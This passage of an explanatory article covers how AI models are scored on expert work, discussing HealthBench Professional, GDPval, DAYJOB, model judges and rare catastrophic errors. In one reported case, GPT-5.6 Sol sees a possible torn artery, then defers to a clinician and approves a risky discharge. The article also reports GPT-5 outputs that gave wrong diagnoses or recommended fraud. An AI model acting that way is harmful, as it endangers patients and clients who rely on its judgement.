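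In medicine, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench, compared with 62.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, and OpenAI adjusted the scores for length, which is sensible given how heavily the original HealthBench rubrics reward added content. The scores measure how well the answers meet a rubric, as judged by GPT-5.4. They don't show whether a physician would have answered better, or how often physicians would agree with GPT-5.4's grades.

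Evidence from law is even thinner. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4, a customer reported that the model scored 91% on the customer's own test, BigLaw Bench. The test may be useful, but a quotation in a product announcement is weak evidence that lawyers would accept the model's work. Lawyers using the *JudgmentBench* rubrics did barely better than chance at identifying the stronger legal work, so even rubrics written by experts need checking.

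Model judges first looked convincing on open-ended conversation, which most raters are competent to judge. A 2023 study found that strong models could agree with human raters on it as often as the raters agreed with each other. Expert work is harder to judge, and a model may judge only part of it well. In the tutoring study, GPT-4o's scores followed those of experienced tutors much more closely on how caring a reply was than on how useful it was.

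Teams building specialist products often combine the two. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* describes a team that used both while building a chatbot to advise teachers. Its experts found repetitive reviewing tiring. A model judge could do much of that reviewing, and the experts could check a sample of its judgments.

### Short briefs and missing facts

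GDPval requests include guidance that a professional would otherwise have to work out, such as where to find data and how to approach the problem. The released requests average 337 words, and graders considered 89% of them well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out this guidance, GPT-5 did worse.

Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *DAYJOB*, built a harder test around this weakness. Professionals wrote 50 healthcare tasks and 80 finance tasks. The healthcare requests average 49 words, with about 20 files to search, and the finance requests average 81 words, with about 26 files. The professionals estimated that a task would take a professional 14 to 17 hours on average. The median task rubric has about 50 criteria, and a model passes a task only if it meets all of them.

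In one task, an urgent-care clinician is about to send a patient home with "textbook Bell's Palsy" and asks the model to interpret the lab results. The clinician doesn't mention that the patient hurt his neck moving furniture and is slurring his speech slightly, which could mean a torn artery. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that the symptoms might have a vascular cause, but concluded, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and found the discharge reasonable. A Grok model given the same record recommended holding the patient for emergency tests.

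As of September 2026, the best of 30 model configurations was Claude Opus 5.5.

| Standard | Opus 5.5, healthcare | Opus 5.5, finance |
|---|---|---|
| Every criterion met | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| At most one criterion missed | 37.8% | 32.9% |
| At least 90% of criteria met | 62.4% | 58.3% |

The median configuration met every criterion in only 0.6% of healthcare attempts and 2.5% of finance attempts.

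These results don't show that professionals would do better, because Finley and colleagues didn't report how often professionals pass. Someone with an independent 98% chance of meeting each of 50 criteria would pass only 36% of tasks. The looser standards aren't obviously fairer, because the criteria are unweighted and a memo that meets 49 out of 50 could still omit something as important as the filing deadline.

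The judge was another Claude model, Opus 4.8, which might favour work by its own family. But it had to open the files, recompute figures and give evidence for every verdict, which left less room for vague preferences than if it had only been asked to pick the better memo. The test comes from the broker Surge AI, which benefits from tests that models still fail.

Models are improving quickly on Surge AI's tests too. Gemini 4 Argon scored 38.3% on *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a November test of work with professional spreadsheets, 28 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The median configuration scored 19.3%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 33.2% of tasks in GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about long professional documents.

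### Clients, rare errors and later results

GDPval leaves out tasks that require communication like the tax lawyer's call to her client, which is how she learned about the bank's loan review. It also leaves out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge or confidential personal data. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) describes a self-contained deliverable as standing in for part of an occupation. DAYJOB has shorter requests, but its instructions are also to do the task as well as possible without asking for clarification. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at asking questions when the answer could change the result, but neither test would give it credit for that.

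A win rate also treats every loss alike. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses rated about 3% of them catastrophic, for example because the model gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, so nearly 2% of all its outputs were catastrophic. The researchers didn't measure how often the professionals' own work was catastrophic, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-5 failed this badly more often than they did.

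Newer models may make fewer of these errors, but a small test can't show that the errors are rare. If a firm checked 220 memos and found no catastrophic errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.4%. The graders also judged the work before any client had acted on it, so GDPval would record a win for a memo that a lawyer preferred even if the client later lost an appeal by relying on it.

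Firms will also usually have someone check a model's work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the average time for a professional who tries a model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w)·H

M is the time the model takes, R is the time to review its output, H is the time to do the task by hand, and w is the model's win rate. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than a person, but the review took 109 minutes. With a win rate of 39%, the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast as doing the 404-minute task by hand. If the win rate rose to 85% and nothing else changed, the process would be 2.3 times as fast as working by hand, and review would take up more than 60% of its total time.

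For many firms, the best comparison is between a professional working alone and one working with a model. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval doesn't cover. The set includes both kinds of work for each task.

### How much expert judgement the scores show

GDPval's human-graded results are strong evidence that models can do work that professionals respect. Experienced practitioners spent over an hour on each comparison and chose GPT-5.2's work more often than work by people in their own occupation. Better formatting explains some of this preference, but probably not all of it, since graders also considered accuracy and whether the work followed the instructions.

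The results are weaker evidence that models can decide what a task requires. The manufacturer asked only what to do, and the first draft of its memo lacked the judgement to work out what was needed. If someone writing a GDPval request asks for a memo on whether to appeal, attaches the assessment letter and says to cover time limits, they have already made that judgement for the model.

DAYJOB tests more of that judgement, and the best models still fail most of its tasks under the strict standard. Some failures are ordinary slips, such as when Qwen 3.8 Max counted electronic payments as printed checks. But in the Bell's palsy case, GPT-5.6 Sol had the medical knowledge and considered the dangerous explanation, then gave it too little weight and deferred to the clinician. Experts find it hard to write down how much weight to give such a doubt, but they can show it by correcting a model's work.

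This weakness can shrink from one model to the next. Claude Opus 5 passed 8.4% of the healthcare tasks and 11.3% of the finance tasks. Its successor, Opus 5.5, passed roughly three times as many healthcare tasks and twice as many finance tasks.
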